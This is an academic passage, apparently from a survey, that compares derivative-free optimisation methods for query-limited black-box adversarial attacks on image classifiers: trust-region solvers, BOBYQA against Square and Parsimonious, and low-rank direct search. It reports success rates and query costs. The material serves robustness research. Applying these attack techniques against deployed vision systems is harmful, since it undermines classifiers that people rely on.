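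Cartis and Roberts (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scalable Subspace Methods for Derivative-Free Nonlinear Least-Squares Optimization*, using test problems with about 100 and about 1,000 variables. As they shrank the subspace, their solver DFBGN did less computation per step but needed more evaluations for a given decrease. With the largest subspace, it used about as many evaluations as a leading full-space solver. Small subspaces did better on the large problems mainly because the full-space solver ran out of time, which matters less to an attacker limited by queries rather than computing time. A stronger reason to use subspaces in attacks is that a budget of a few thousand queries is too small to build many full-space models, however much computing time is available. The test objectives were also sums of squares, a structure that DFBGN exploits but an ordinary attack loss lacks.

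Rounded scores set a lower limit on the useful radius. If the network rounds the loss to three decimals, the measured decrease can be wrong by up to 0.001. With ten directions on a CIFAR-10 image and a gradient of length 1, the predicted decrease falls to 0.001 at a radius of about 0.018. Below that radius, rounding can decide whether a step passes the ratio test. The method may then keep shrinking the radius, which makes the next test less reliable.

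### Spreading and reusing the sample points

A model can match every queried loss and still be badly wrong between the sample points. Suppose the attacker samples at $(0.5,\,0)$ and $(0.5,\,0.05)$, two directions less than six degrees apart. The model's slope along the second coordinate then depends only on the difference between two losses measured 0.05 apart. If the service rounds losses to two decimals, that slope can be wrong by 0.2, compared with 0.02 if the second sample were at $(0,\,0.5)$.

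Uneven spacing does damage even when the losses are exact. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance and the longest sample direction has length $\delta$. Chen and colleagues prove in *CLARSTA* that the error in a linear model's slopes is at most

$$\frac M2\left(2+\sqrt p\,\big\|\hat R^{-1}\big\|\right)\delta ,$$

where $\hat R$ contains the sample directions, written in the coordinates of the subspace and divided by $\delta$. For perpendicular directions of equal length, $\|\hat R^{-1}\|$ is 1, and with $p=2$ the bound is $1.7M\delta$. For the two nearly parallel directions it is about 14, and the bound rises to $11M\delta$.

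New random directions are easy to make perpendicular, so poor spacing is mainly a problem when the attacker reuses old points to save queries. After a move, several images with known losses are still close to the new one. In the worked example, the attacker used the quadratic model to move to $(0.55,\,-0.15)$, which is only 0.16 from the sample at $(0.5,\,0)$. But every old sample lies in the same plane, so an attacker who built the next model only from them would search that plane again.

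CLARSTA has explicit rules for which points to keep:

- It always removes a set number of old directions to make room for new ones.
- It removes any point that is too far away relative to the new radius.
- It continues removing directions until those left are far enough from being parallel. Each time, it prefers to drop a distant point whose removal leaves the others well spread.
- It fills the gaps with random directions perpendicular to those it kept.

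With ten directions, keeping five reduces the number of queries per iteration from eleven to six. The attacker can run more iterations with the same total number of queries, but each one explores only five new directions. CLARSTA also discards all its old directions at regular intervals, because its convergence guarantee depends on drawing entirely new subspaces.

As in three-point search, stored losses stop being usable when the attacker tests a universal perturbation on changing batches.

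### Four ways to build the region and the model

The published methods differ in where they build the model, which constraints they accept and what shape the trust region has.

| Method | Model | Space searched | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRFD-S | Finite-difference gradient, optional curvature | All $n$ variables | Convex |
| RSDFO-Q | Interpolated quadratic | Random subspace | None |
| CLARSTA | Interpolated linear | Random subspace | Convex |
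| RETRO | Linear or quadratic | Random subspace, ellipsoidal region | None |

*A Finite-Difference Trust-Region Method for Convexly Constrained Smooth Optimization* (Davar and Grapiglia, 2026) introduced TRFD-S. The method estimates all $n$ slopes by forward differences, so each new gradient takes $n$ queries. It can estimate curvature from successive gradients without further queries. It needs a new gradient after each accepted step. After a rejected step, it keeps the old gradient if the new radius is at least $\sqrt n$ times the finite-difference distance, and tries a shorter step with one query. On a CIFAR-10 image, 10,000 queries would cover three gradients and their trial steps. TRFD-S is competitive with leading solvers on standard test problems, but the number of queries per gradient makes it poorly suited to images unless the attacker first reduces the number of variables.

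RSDFO-Q is a subspace method that fits a quadratic by interpolation. Chen, Hare and Wiebe (2023) describe another, QARSTA, in *Q-fully quadratic modeling and its application in a random subspace derivative-free method*. QARSTA determines every coefficient of the quadratic and, for two directions, uses the same six-point pattern as the worked example.

Both methods use one radius for all directions, although each iteration tests only a few of them. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Random-subspace Ellipsoidal Trust-region Methods for Derivative-free Optimization*, point out that this can make the ratio test misleading. Suppose the gradient has length 1, but its projection onto the subspace has length only 0.01. With a radius of 1, the model may correctly predict a decrease of 0.01. The ratio is then 1, and the method doubles the radius in every direction, even though the subspace was poor and the step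 provided no information about directions outside it.

Their method, RETRO, replaces the ball with an ellipsoid,

$$\{\,x+s:\ s^{\top}Ss\le\Delta^2\,\},$$

where $s$ is now a change to the whole image. The longest permitted step along a unit direction $u$ is $\Delta/\sqrt{u^{\top}Su}$. After a very good prediction, RETRO enlarges the whole ellipsoid and stretches it further within the sampled subspace. After a bad one it does the reverse. It can also use the shape of the ellipsoid to choose the next subspace.

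In tests on problems with 1,000 variables, this reduced the number of evaluations compared with QARSTA. The problems were built so that the function varied in only a few directions, and RETRO gained most when its subspace had exactly that many dimensions. An attacker would not know this number in advance. The matrix $S$ also has $n^2$ entries, about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image but 22.7 billion for a 224 by 224 colour image, so an attacker would need a compact way to store it.

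Several of these papers mention attacks as a possible application, but their experiments use general test problems. BOBYQA, the next trust-region method in this comparison, has been tested on attacks.

### Staying inside the perturbation bound

The perturbation bound and the valid pixel range are both convex constraints under the usual norms, so CLARSTA and TRFD-S can handle them in principle. CLARSTA minimises its model over the part of the subspace that the constraints appear to allow, then moves the proposed point to the nearest permitted one, which for an $\ell_\infty$ bound means clipping each pixel value. It then compares the loss of the clipped image with the loss its model predicted before clipping. If clipping removes most of the predicted decrease, the ratio of actual to predicted decrease falls and the trust-region radius shrinks.

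Every image that CLARSTA moves to satisfies the constraints, but its sample points may not. Exceeding $\varepsilon$ while sampling is harmless, because the network can still evaluate the image and the attacker never submits it as a result. Invalid pixel values are a bigger problem when querying a service that accepts ordinary image files, because those files cannot represent a value such as −0.02. A tester running the network locally can still query such an image.

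When points outside the constraints are unusable, Chen and colleagues suggest trying the opposite direction and drawing a new one if that also fails. They report that this works well in practice, but it is unlikely to work on images. An MNIST digit has hundreds of pixels at exactly zero. A random direction that changes every pixel pushes about half of these below zero, and the opposite direction pushes the other half below zero. A newly drawn direction will almost certainly have the same problem.

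The attacker could instead clip each sample and use the change that remains as the sample direction. The directions would no longer be perpendicular, but they only have to be reasonably spread out for the model to work. The attacker could also change one pixel at a time, since a pixel at one end of its range can always move the other way. Davar and Grapiglia provide a version of TRFD-S that keeps even the samples within the bounds, and its finite differences already change one variable at a time.

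CLARSTA's tests compared it with COBYLA, an older solver that also uses linear models, and went up to 10,000 variables. That is more than three times as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, but far fewer than a typical ImageNet image has. The tests measured how well CLARSTA minimises functions, so its success rate in attacks on images remains unknown.

### Does curvature pay?

A quadratic model lets the attacker choose a step of about the right length on the first try, rather than finding the length by trial and error as with a linear model. In the worked example, correcting one bad step from the linear model took only one query, while the quadratic model needed three more queries than the linear model to estimate the curvatures.

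Curvature is also harder to measure than slope. If each loss has an error of up to $s$, a second difference can be wrong by up to $4s/h^2$ and a forward difference by up to $2s/h$. For losses rounded to three decimals and $h=0.1$, these limits are 0.2 and 0.01. The gap widens as $h$ gets smaller.

The function being attacked may also have little true curvature. A network of piecewise-linear units produces scores made of planes joined at kinks, so the margin between two scores, or between two log-probabilities, has zero curvature almost everywhere. A second difference measured over a sizeable distance picks up the kinks between the sample points and doesn't estimate the curvature at the current image. The attacker can still use it to judge how far a slope is likely to last.

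In *Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods*, Berglund, Khirirat and Wang (2022) tested a quadratic model on an attack. Their method, ZO-RSN, is a Newton method, so it steps towards the minimum of a local quadratic. It measures slopes and curvatures in a random subspace, using the same pattern of sample points as QARSTA. It has no trust region, so it doesn't set a radius by comparing the actual decrease with the predicted one.

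The attack version of ZO-RSN changes three randomly chosen pixels at a time and samples at a distance of 0.1. It forces the estimated curvatures into a positive range so that the quadratic always has a minimum, then minimises the quadratic subject to the $\ell_\infty$ bound. If this doesn't lower the loss, the method adds another pixel to the subspace and tries again, up to a total of 20.

Recovering from a bad step this way takes many queries. With three pixels, the model takes nine new queries and the trial step one more. An iteration that fails every time until it reaches 20 pixels takes 248 queries. A trust-region method would shorten the step instead, which would take one query per attempt if it kept its model.

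Berglund and colleagues compared ZO-RSN with ZOHA-Gauss-DC, a "Hessian-aware" attack (the Hessian is the matrix of curvatures). ZOHA-Gauss-DC measures curvature along $b$ random Gaussian directions and combines the results into a matrix for the whole image:

$$\tilde H=\frac{1}{2bh^2}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big|F(x+hu_i)-2F(x)+F(x-hu_i)\big|\,u_iu_i^{\top}+\lambda I .$$

It uses this matrix to rescale the estimated gradient, so that steps are shorter in directions where the loss appears to curve sharply. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The formula uses only the losses needed for central differences and the stored current loss, so an attacker who already uses central differences gets this kind of curvature information without further loss evaluations. ZOHA-Gauss-DC also checks that each step decreases the loss.

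The test was an untargeted attack on an MNIST network with 98.84% accuracy. A run succeeded when the loss, a margin between log-probabilities, reached −1, which meant that a wrong class was at least 2.7 times as probable as the right one. This is stricter than requiring only a misclassification. (The printed formula puts the two terms of the margin in the order used for a targeted attack.) A run failed if it had not succeeded within 50,000 queries.

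| | ZO-RSN | ZOHA-Gauss-DC |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 95.33% |
| Median queries | 2,336 | 815 |
| Mean queries | 2,510 | 4,164 |
| Most queries in one run | 8,239 | 50,000 |

ZO-RSN succeeded every time and had the lower mean, but ZOHA-Gauss-DC was almost three times as fast on the typical image. ZOHA-Gauss-DC's mean is high because of its failed runs. The maximum of 50,000 indicates that the mean counts each failed run as using the full query budget. If so, the 4.67% of runs that failed contribute about 2,335 queries to the mean of 4,164, and the successful runs averaged about 1,920 queries, fewer than ZO-RSN's 2,510.

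The ranking by mean therefore depends on the cap. With a budget of 10,000 queries, ZO-RSN's results would not change, since none of its runs took more than 8,239. ZOHA-Gauss-DC would rank first, because its charged mean would fall to at most about 2,300. Berglund and colleagues' conclusion that ZO-RSN can attack under a tighter query limit is true for a tester who needs every attack to succeed and can use more than 8,000 queries per image. However, ZOHA-Gauss-DC needed 815 queries to succeed on half of the images, whereas ZO-RSN needed 2,336.

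A separate run on 100 images shows the same pattern in the average loss. After 2,000 queries, the loss was 1.94 above the best possible value for ZO-RSN and 0.37 above it for ZOHA-Gauss-DC. The two methods were level after 4,000 queries. After 6,000, ZO-RSN was ahead, at 0.024 above the best possible value compared with 0.147 for ZOHA-Gauss-DC.

The choice of directions may explain the slow start better than the use of curvature does. When every step succeeds at the first attempt, ZO-RSN uses ten queries to change three pixels. In 815 queries it could change about 240 of the image's 784 pixels, fewer than a third, whereas a single step along Gaussian directions changes them all. Both methods use curvature, and they also differ in their directions and in how they recover from a bad step, so the experiment cannot show whether either would do worse without curvature.

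Newer work comes closer to testing the effect of curvature alone. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZoVH, which estimates the gradient and the curvature from the same queries. It can also reuse queries from recent steps, assuming the image has changed only a little since then. In an attack on an MNIST network, ZoVH needed about a third as many iterations as plain finite differences without reusing old queries, and fewer still when it reused the queries from four steps.

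Some of that gain comes from better gradients. ZoVH subtracts the average loss of the sampled images before it estimates anything, which also makes the gradient less noisy. ZoAR, a related method from *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025), also subtracts the average and reuses queries but estimates no curvature. In that paper's MNIST attack, ZoAR was 5.92 times as fast as plain finite differences when both used the same adaptive step-size rule, so a large speed-up is possible without curvature.

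In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, ZoVH with reuse needed fewer iterations than ZoAR. Both methods reuse queries, so this is the best evidence here that curvature helps an attack. However, the comparison used one small network and measured iterations instead of queries. Neither method adjusts a radius, and curvature might add less to a trust-region attack, which can correct an overlong linear step with one query.

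## BOBYQA against four specialised attacks

BOBYQA (Bound Optimization BY Quadratic Approximation) is a general-purpose trust-region solver that Michael Powell published in 2009. The user sets a lower and an upper limit for each variable, which is the form an $\ell_\infty$ bound takes. In *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) adapted it into a targeted attack on images and compared it with three attacks designed for neural networks. They concluded that BOBYQA was the better choice under tight perturbation bounds and against defended networks. Their larger comparison, published in a journal in 2021, added a fourth rival and found a narrower advantage. Both sets of results are limited to the networks and attacks of 2020 and 2021.

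### Fitting the solver to an image

BOBYQA fits a quadratic to fewer losses than the quadratic has coefficients, so many quadratics match the data. It picks the one whose curvature matrix $H_k$ differs least from the previous one:

$$\min\ \|H_k-H_{k-1}\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_k(y_i)=F(y_i)\ \text{ for every sample point } y_i ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The memory this takes grows at least with the square of the number of variables, which rules out a whole image.

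Ughi and colleagues therefore optimise a small batch of $b$ pixel values at a time and hold the rest fixed. An $\ell_\infty$ bound allows this because it limits each value separately. For each batch, the attack works as follows:

1. Change each of the $b$ values in turn and query the network.
2. Fit a linear model to these losses and the current one.
3. Minimise the model inside the trust region and the pixel limits, query the proposed image, replace the least useful sample point and refit. Repeat this a few times.
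4. Add the resulting change to the perturbation and go on to the next batch.

The attack uses a linear model, despite the quadratic approximation in its name. It visits pixels in order of local variance, starting with those whose eight neighbours in the same colour channel differ most in brightness. It therefore reaches edges and textures before flat areas.

On a large image, changing even a well-chosen batch of 25 pixel values has little effect. The attack therefore starts on a coarse grid, where each variable shifts a whole block of pixels by the same amount. In the 2021 version, the first grid has 2 by 2 blocks in each of three colour channels, or 12 variables. Each later grid halves the width of the blocks and so has four times as many variables. Changes on a finer grid add to the earlier ones, and the total has to stay within the bound, so a pixel that has moved up by $\varepsilon$ can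 only come back down.

A rough calculation shows why blocks help. Suppose the loss is linear and the slopes of the pixels in a block have similar sizes but random signs. Moving a block $w$ pixels wide then typically changes the loss about $w$ times as much as moving one pixel, because the sum of $w^2$ such slopes is about $w$ times the size of one slope. For the first grid on a 299 by 299 image, $w$ is about 150. The effect is larger if neighbouring pixels tend to have slopes of the same sign.

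The grid also determines how far an attack gets before its queries run out. The counts below assume batches of 25, one pass over each grid, a stored current loss and, as in the 2020 study, five trust-region steps per batch.

| Grid | Variables | Batches | Queries | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 2 | 58 | 75 |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 8 | 232 | 307 |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 31 | 923 | 1,230 |
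| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 123 | 3,687 | 4,917 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 492 | 14,748 | 19,665 |

On CIFAR-10, a budget of 3,000 queries runs out about halfway through the 32 by 32 grid, where each block is a single pixel. On ImageNet, 15,000 queries run out about two-thirds of the way through the 64 by 64 grid, whose blocks are nearly five pixels wide, so the attack would never adjust pixels individually. Without the grid, 15,000 queries would cover 12,500 of the 268,203 pixel values, fewer than 5%.

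### The four rivals

GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a small population of altered images and queries the network on each one. It picks pairs of parents, favouring images with lower losses, and builds each new image by taking every pixel from one parent or the other. It then changes some pixels of the new images at random, and carries the best existing image unchanged into the next generation.

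The Frank-Wolfe attack estimates the gradient by finite differences, using 25 random directions per step in the 2021 comparison. It applies momentum, averaging each estimate with earlier ones so that some of the random error cancels. It then finds the corner of the permitted box farthest downhill according to this average and moves the image part of the way there. Any point between two permitted images is also permitted, so the image always stays within the bound.

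Parsimonious, which the 2020 study calls COMBI, considers only perturbations in which every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down. It starts with every value at $-\varepsilon$ and divides the image into square blocks. It switches a block to $+\varepsilon$ if this lowers the loss, and can switch it back later. After working through the blocks, it splits them into smaller ones and repeats the process.

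Square Attack also moves values by the full $\varepsilon$, but chooses its moves at random. At each step it picks a square in the image, gives each colour channel in the square a random sign, queries the result and keeps the change if the loss falls. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Each query tests a complete move, whereas BOBYQA uses 25 queries to measure slopes before its first move on a batch of 25.

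### Why the largest changes suit this bound

The perturbations that Parsimonious and Square consider are the corners, or vertices, of the box that an $\ell_\infty$ bound defines. If the loss is close to linear inside the box, with slope $g_i$ for pixel value $i$, the best perturbation is always a corner:

$$\min_{|d_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i g_i d_i=-\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|,\qquad\text{reached at } d_i=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i).$$

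For example, with slopes of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.02 and a bound of 0.05, the best change is $(-0.05,\,0.05,\,-0.05)$, and it lowers the loss by 0.021. The third pixel contributes very little, but it still pays to move it all the way. Under an $\ell_2$ bound, the best change would instead be proportional to the slopes. (A pixel near black or white may reach the end of its range before it has moved by $\varepsilon$.)

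An attack that stays at the corners needs to find only a sign for each variable. A CIFAR-10 image still has $2^{3072}$ corners, but a 2 by 2 grid with three channels has only 4,096.

BOBYQA can stop anywhere in the box, but in practice it also ends up at the corners. With an initial radius of a third of the permitted range, the solver in the 2020 study usually reached a corner within five steps and hardly moved after that. BOBYQA therefore differs from Parsimonious and Square mainly in how it chooses the signs, since all three tend to use the full permitted change.

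Ughi and colleagues expect the choice of signs to matter more as the bound tightens. With a loose bound, a large share of the corners may fool the network, so a simple search soon finds one. With a tight bound, few corners work, and a linear model of the slopes should help to find them. Such a model is also more accurate over short distances. The argument is reasonable, but their CIFAR-10 results do not always fit it.

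### The 2020 study

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ughi and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network, with and without defensive distillation. They took ten images from each class and targeted all nine wrong labels, which gave 900 attacks for each bound. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception-v3, with and without adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. They chose these images and targets at random and ran between 114 and 303 attacks for each combination of network and bound. BOBYQA worked in batches of 50 and used the coarse grid only on ImageNet, starting with 4 by 4 blocks.

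On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.02 and 3,000 queries, BOBYQA's success rate was 1.15 times Square's on the ordinary network and 1.59 times on the distilled one. With looser bounds, the simpler attacks needed fewer queries. When the bound is loose, the paper recommends Square for small images and Parsimonious for large ones. It recommends BOBYQA when the bound is tight or the network has a defence.

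The evidence on defences is weaker than the recommendation suggests. On ImageNet, with a bound of 0.01 and 15,000 queries, adversarial training lowered Parsimonious's success rate by 7.8 percentage points and BOBYQA's by 5.1. Ughi and colleagues take this as a sign that defences affect BOBYQA less. However, a success rate that starts lower has less room to fall, so the drops are hard to interpret without the starting rates. The 2.7-point difference between them amounts to three or four attacks in samples of 116 and 149.

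Some of the defended networks on MNIST and ImageNet were also easier to fool than the ordinary ones when the bound was loose. The explanation offered is that the defences focus on small perturbations. If so, the tests with loose bounds are weak evidence of how well an attack works against an effective defence.

### The 2021 study

The later comparison used ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each with and without a stronger form of adversarial training from a group at MIT. On CIFAR-10, Ughi and colleagues again ran 900 targeted attacks for each bound, with 3,000 queries per attack. On ImageNet, they ran 160 or 200 attacks for each network and bound, with 15,000 queries per attack. BOBYQA now worked in batches of 25 and used the coarse grid on both datasets. For the other four attacks, they used the public code and published settings.

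These are the success rates for the three strongest attacks in four of the tests:

| Test | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, bound 0.05, 1,000 queries | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, bound 0.005, 3,000 queries | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, bound 0.05, 3,000 queries | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, bound 0.1, 15,000 queries | 7% | 33% | 24% |

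On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Square's success curve was consistently above the others. Even at a bound of 0.005, its success rate was 1.5 times that of BOBYQA or Parsimonious. The 2020 study found the opposite at a bound of 0.02, and Square's lead also does not fit the expectation that model-based methods gain an advantage as the bound tightens.

The ImageNet results fit that expectation better. On the ordinary network, Parsimonious averaged 4.5 points below Square across the bounds, but its success rate fell less as the bound tightened, and BOBYQA's fell the least. At the tightest bound, BOBYQA's curve was level with or above that of Parsimonious, and its final success rate was 1.42 times Square's.

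Adversarial training changed the ranking of the attacks more than the bound did. Parsimonious became the strongest attack on defended networks in almost every test, while Square's success rate fell to 7% on ImageNet, even with a bound of 0.1. A tester who used only Square would have greatly overestimated that network's robustness to the other attacks.

Frank-Wolfe came close to the best attacks on CIFAR-10 when the bound was very tight, but it did much worse on ImageNet and on defended networks. On the ordinary ImageNet network with a bound of 0.05, Square's success rate was 1.66 times Frank-Wolfe's. GenAttack beat Frank-Wolfe on ImageNet at a bound of 0.1 and otherwise had the lowest success rate of the five attacks.

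These results remove much of the original case for BOBYQA. It generally performed worse than Parsimonious on adversarially trained networks. At tight bounds, it kept its advantage on ImageNet but lost it on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change the whole image, even though BOBYQA now included a coarse grid, which the 2020 version lacked. The network and the defence had also changed, so it is unclear from the two studies which change reversed the order.

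The ImageNet advantage is also uncertain. Ughi and colleagues repeatedly resampled half of the attacks to see how much the curves varied. At a bound of 0.01, they had only 70% confidence that BOBYQA was better than Square. On CIFAR-10, the 90% intervals were narrow and barely overlapped. They may be too narrow if the resampling treated each attack as independent, because the 900 attacks used only 100 images. Resampling only half of the data, however, widens the intervals.

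The attacks may also differ in their loss functions. Ughi and colleagues define one loss for the whole study but do not say whether they substituted it for the losses in the other attacks' public code. If they didn't, the loss could explain part of any gap between the attacks.

BOBYQA also took longer to run than every other attack except Parsimonious. On ImageNet, 1,000 queries took 43.7 seconds with BOBYQA, 51.8 with Parsimonious, 18.6 with Frank-Wolfe, 12.7 with Square and 11.7 with GenAttack. At those rates, a full budget of 15,000 queries would take about 11 minutes with BOBYQA and just over three with Square. The times are averages over ten attacks, and the code had not been optimised for speed.

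### Attacks limited to 1,000 pixel values

Ughi and colleagues also ran a test in which the attacks could change only the 1,000 pixel values with the highest local variance. They chose this restriction because some defences filter out fine detail, and because some real attacks must stay within part of an image, as when a perturbation has to look like graffiti on a road sign. The test covered the three strongest attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. None used large blocks. Square changed one pixel at a time, Parsimonious started on its finest grid and BOBYQA worked without its coarse grid.

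BOBYQA had the highest success rate when the bound was tight. Parsimonious and Square were almost identical at loose bounds, but Parsimonious was more efficient at a bound of 0.05. One possible reason is that Square draws its pixels at random, so 1,000 draws from 1,000 pixels would miss about 37% of them. BOBYQA could cover all 1,000 in about 1,200 queries, at 30 queries per batch.

The same restriction on ImageNet produced no successes within 15,000 queries. The 1,000 values make up less than 0.4% of an ImageNet image, compared with almost a third of a CIFAR-10 image.

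From the CIFAR-10 results, the paper concludes that the coarse grid reduces the number of queries without changing how the methods compare. The results do not support this well. Square beat BOBYQA on the whole image with blocks, even at a bound of 0.005, but BOBYQA beat Square at tight bounds on 1,000 pixels without blocks. Either the blocks or the number of pixels could have caused the reversal, because the test changed both. Still, the results give no reason to think that blocks help all three attacks equally. Square loses its main way of making large moves when its squares shrink to one pixel, while BOBYQA can still move 25 pixels together.

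### How much comes from the trust region

Royer questions whether BOBYQA's results can count as the performance of an off-the-shelf solver, given how much the attack adds to it. The two studies tested several of the parts separately:

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of pixels | Success curves on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for random batches, a random division of the image and variance order | Variance order was consistently best |
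| Batch size | Average loss over 20 images for batches of 25, 50 and 100 | Little effect; 25 was slightly better on ImageNet |
| Curvature | Loss on one MNIST image, linear against quadratic model | Same progress per batch, but the quadratic needed more queries |
| Coarse grid | Loss on a single ImageNet image | A large effect, in the judgement of Ughi and colleagues |
| Trust region | None | |

The curvature test helps assess whether quadratic models justify their extra queries. With a batch of 50, the linear model needs 51 loss evaluations and the quadratic model needs 101, even though this quadratic model omits the mixed curvatures. The extra 50 queries brought no visible benefit. This is consistent with the idea that piecewise-linear networks have little useful curvature, but one image with the loose bound of 0.3 is very weak evidence.

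The evidence for the coarse grid is also thin, because it is a loss curve for one image, which cannot show how many more attacks succeed. Ughi and colleagues also tried other ways of spreading a few variables over the image, including smooth interpolation between grid points and random groups of pixels. None improved on plain blocks enough to justify the added complexity.

No experiment kept the pixel order and the grid but removed the trust region. A simple test would measure the 25 slopes in a batch, move each value to its limit on the downhill side, and check the result with one query. This would take 26 queries per batch instead of about 30. BOBYQA's later steps can correct a value whose best direction changes when the other values move, and the test would show whether that is worth the extra queries. Even in the full attack, about five-sixths of the queries measure slopes one variable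 at a time, which is a finite-difference calculation.

Frank-Wolfe is the closest comparison with random finite differences. Like BOBYQA, it builds a linear approximation from 25 directions, but its directions are random, while BOBYQA's are blocks or selected pixels. It also uses momentum and a different rule for choosing the step. Ughi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects, and that the choice of directions may explain some of BOBYQA's lead.

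The ranking suggests that the choice of search directions matters a great deal. The three strongest attacks, Square, Parsimonious and BOBYQA, all change square blocks of neighbouring pixels. The two weakest, GenAttack and Frank-Wolfe, reduce the number of variables by tying together random sets of pixels. Frank-Wolfe came closest to the top three on CIFAR-10, where the images are small and blocks help less. Square and Parsimonious fit no model, yet one or the other beat BOBYQA in most tests on whole images. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not proof, but it makes blocks a better explanation than the trust region for most of BOBYQA's success on large images.

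The best evidence for the trust-region model is the test with 1,000 pixels, where all three attacks worked on the same high-variance pixels without large blocks. BOBYQA won at tight bounds, where a linear model should be most accurate. But the test used only one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the two rival attacks ran outside the settings their designers chose.

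## Low-rank perturbations: direct search against finite differences

The BOBYQA studies suggest that moving groups of pixels together helps an attack more than the way it chooses its steps. But the attacks in those studies grouped pixels differently, so the results can't show which search method is best when the groups are the same. An experiment that Royer presented in Toulouse in March 2026 comes closer to that comparison. It restricts the perturbation to a compact form and runs three direct searches and one random finite-difference method on the same variables.

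### Two thin factors

One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image is a 32 by 32 matrix. A change to that channel has rank at most $r$ if it is the product of a matrix $U$ with $r$ columns and a matrix $V$ with $r$ rows. With $r=1$, the factors are a single column and a single row. On a 3 by 3 image, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0&-0.02\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0&-0.02\\0.02&0&-0.04\\-0.01&0&0.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

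A rank-one perturbation is a column multiplied by a row, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same pattern. For a 32 by 32 channel, 64 numbers determine all 1,024 pixel changes. Changing one number in the column alters a whole row of pixels, so it can affect the loss much more than changing a single pixel does. A uniform square is also rank-one, because its column and row can be constant inside the square and zero outside it.

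The experiment builds on the white-box attack from *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024). That attack uses a separate pair of factors for each colour channel, so a rank-$r$ change to a CIFAR-10 image has $3\times(32r+32r)=192r$ variables. Royer uses the same formula but doesn't say how it treats colour. If Royer also factors each channel separately, the change has 576 variables at rank 3, 1,728 at rank 9, 3,072 at rank 16 and 6,144 at rank 32.

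The factors therefore reduce the number of variables only below rank 16, since at rank 16 they contain as many numbers as the image has pixel values. A 32 by 32 matrix cannot have a rank above 32, so the highest setting allows every possible perturbation but uses twice as many numbers as necessary. The extra numbers are redundant, since changes such as doubling $U$ and halving $V$ leave the image unchanged.

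Low-rank changes are enough to fool an undefended network when the attacker has gradients. Savostianova and colleagues attacked an undefended WideResNet-28-10 image classifier on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, holding the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation constant. Starting from random factors, the low-rank attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% at a tenth of the full rank, 2.5% at three tenths and 1.7% at half. These fractions correspond to ranks of about 3, 9 and 16, three of the four that Royer tested. Ordinary projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 1.8%. Against four adversarially trained networks, the low-rank attack at a tenth of the full rank left accuracy 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the ordinary attack did.

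### A step that doubles or halves

Probabilistic direct search, which Gratton, Royer and colleagues (2014), in *Direct search based on probabilistic descent*, analysed, tries a few random directions at each iteration. In its one-dimensional form it draws a direction $u$ and queries $x+\alpha u$ and $x-\alpha u$, where $x$ now stands for the list of variables. It moves to a trial point only if

$$F(x\pm\alpha u)<F(x)-c\,\alpha^2\|u\|^2 ,$$

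for some small constant $c>0$. After a success it doubles the step size $\alpha$, and after a failure it stays where it is and halves $\alpha$.

This acceptance test, called sufficient decrease, rejects long moves that barely lower the loss. Each accepted move must lower the loss by more than $c\alpha^2\|u\|^2$, so if the loss is bounded below, the search cannot keep taking long steps forever.

The advantage of using opposite directions is that, on a smooth loss, one of $u$ and $-u$ points downhill unless the slope along that line is zero. Two independent random directions would both point uphill about a quarter of the time.

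The one-dimensional method queries the same kind of pair as stochastic three-point search (STP), but it differs in how it sets the step and accepts a move. In the earlier example, $F(x)=x_1^2+4x_2^2$, the loss at $(0.7,\,0.1)$ is 0.53, and only a step shorter than 0.2 along the direction $(0,1)$ can lower it. STP with a fixed step of 0.5 fails whenever it draws this direction. Direct search halves the step after each failure, so if it kept drawing this direction, it would fail at 0.5 and 0.25 and then reach a loss of 0.4925 at 0.125. With $c=0.1$, the move needs a decrease of only 0.0016, so the search accepts it and doubles the step.

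The step doubles after a success and halves after a failure, so it tends towards a length at which half of the iterations succeed. STP's fixed and decreasing steps don't respond to the success rate. The sufficient-decrease test also depends on the scale of the loss. If the attacker divided the loss in this example by 1,000 and kept the same $c$, the search would reject the final move, but STP would still accept it.

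The number of queries per iteration can differ too. *Non-convergence Analysis of Probabilistic Direct Search* (2026) distinguishes complete polling, which tries every direction and takes the best, from opportunistic polling, which moves to the first trial point that passes. With opportunistic polling, the one-dimensional method takes one query when the first side it tries succeeds, whereas STP always takes two.

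### Four methods on the same factors

Royer applied these methods to the entries of $U$ and $V$:

| Method | Directions at each iteration | Most queries, rank 3 | Most queries, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS, deterministic direct search | A fixed set that covers all the variables | 1,152 | 12,288 |
| DS-PD(1), probabilistic | One random direction and its opposite | 2 | 2 |
| DS-PD(rank), probabilistic | $r$ random directions and their opposites | 6 | 64 |
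| GFM, gradient-free method | One random direction, both ways | 2 | 2 |

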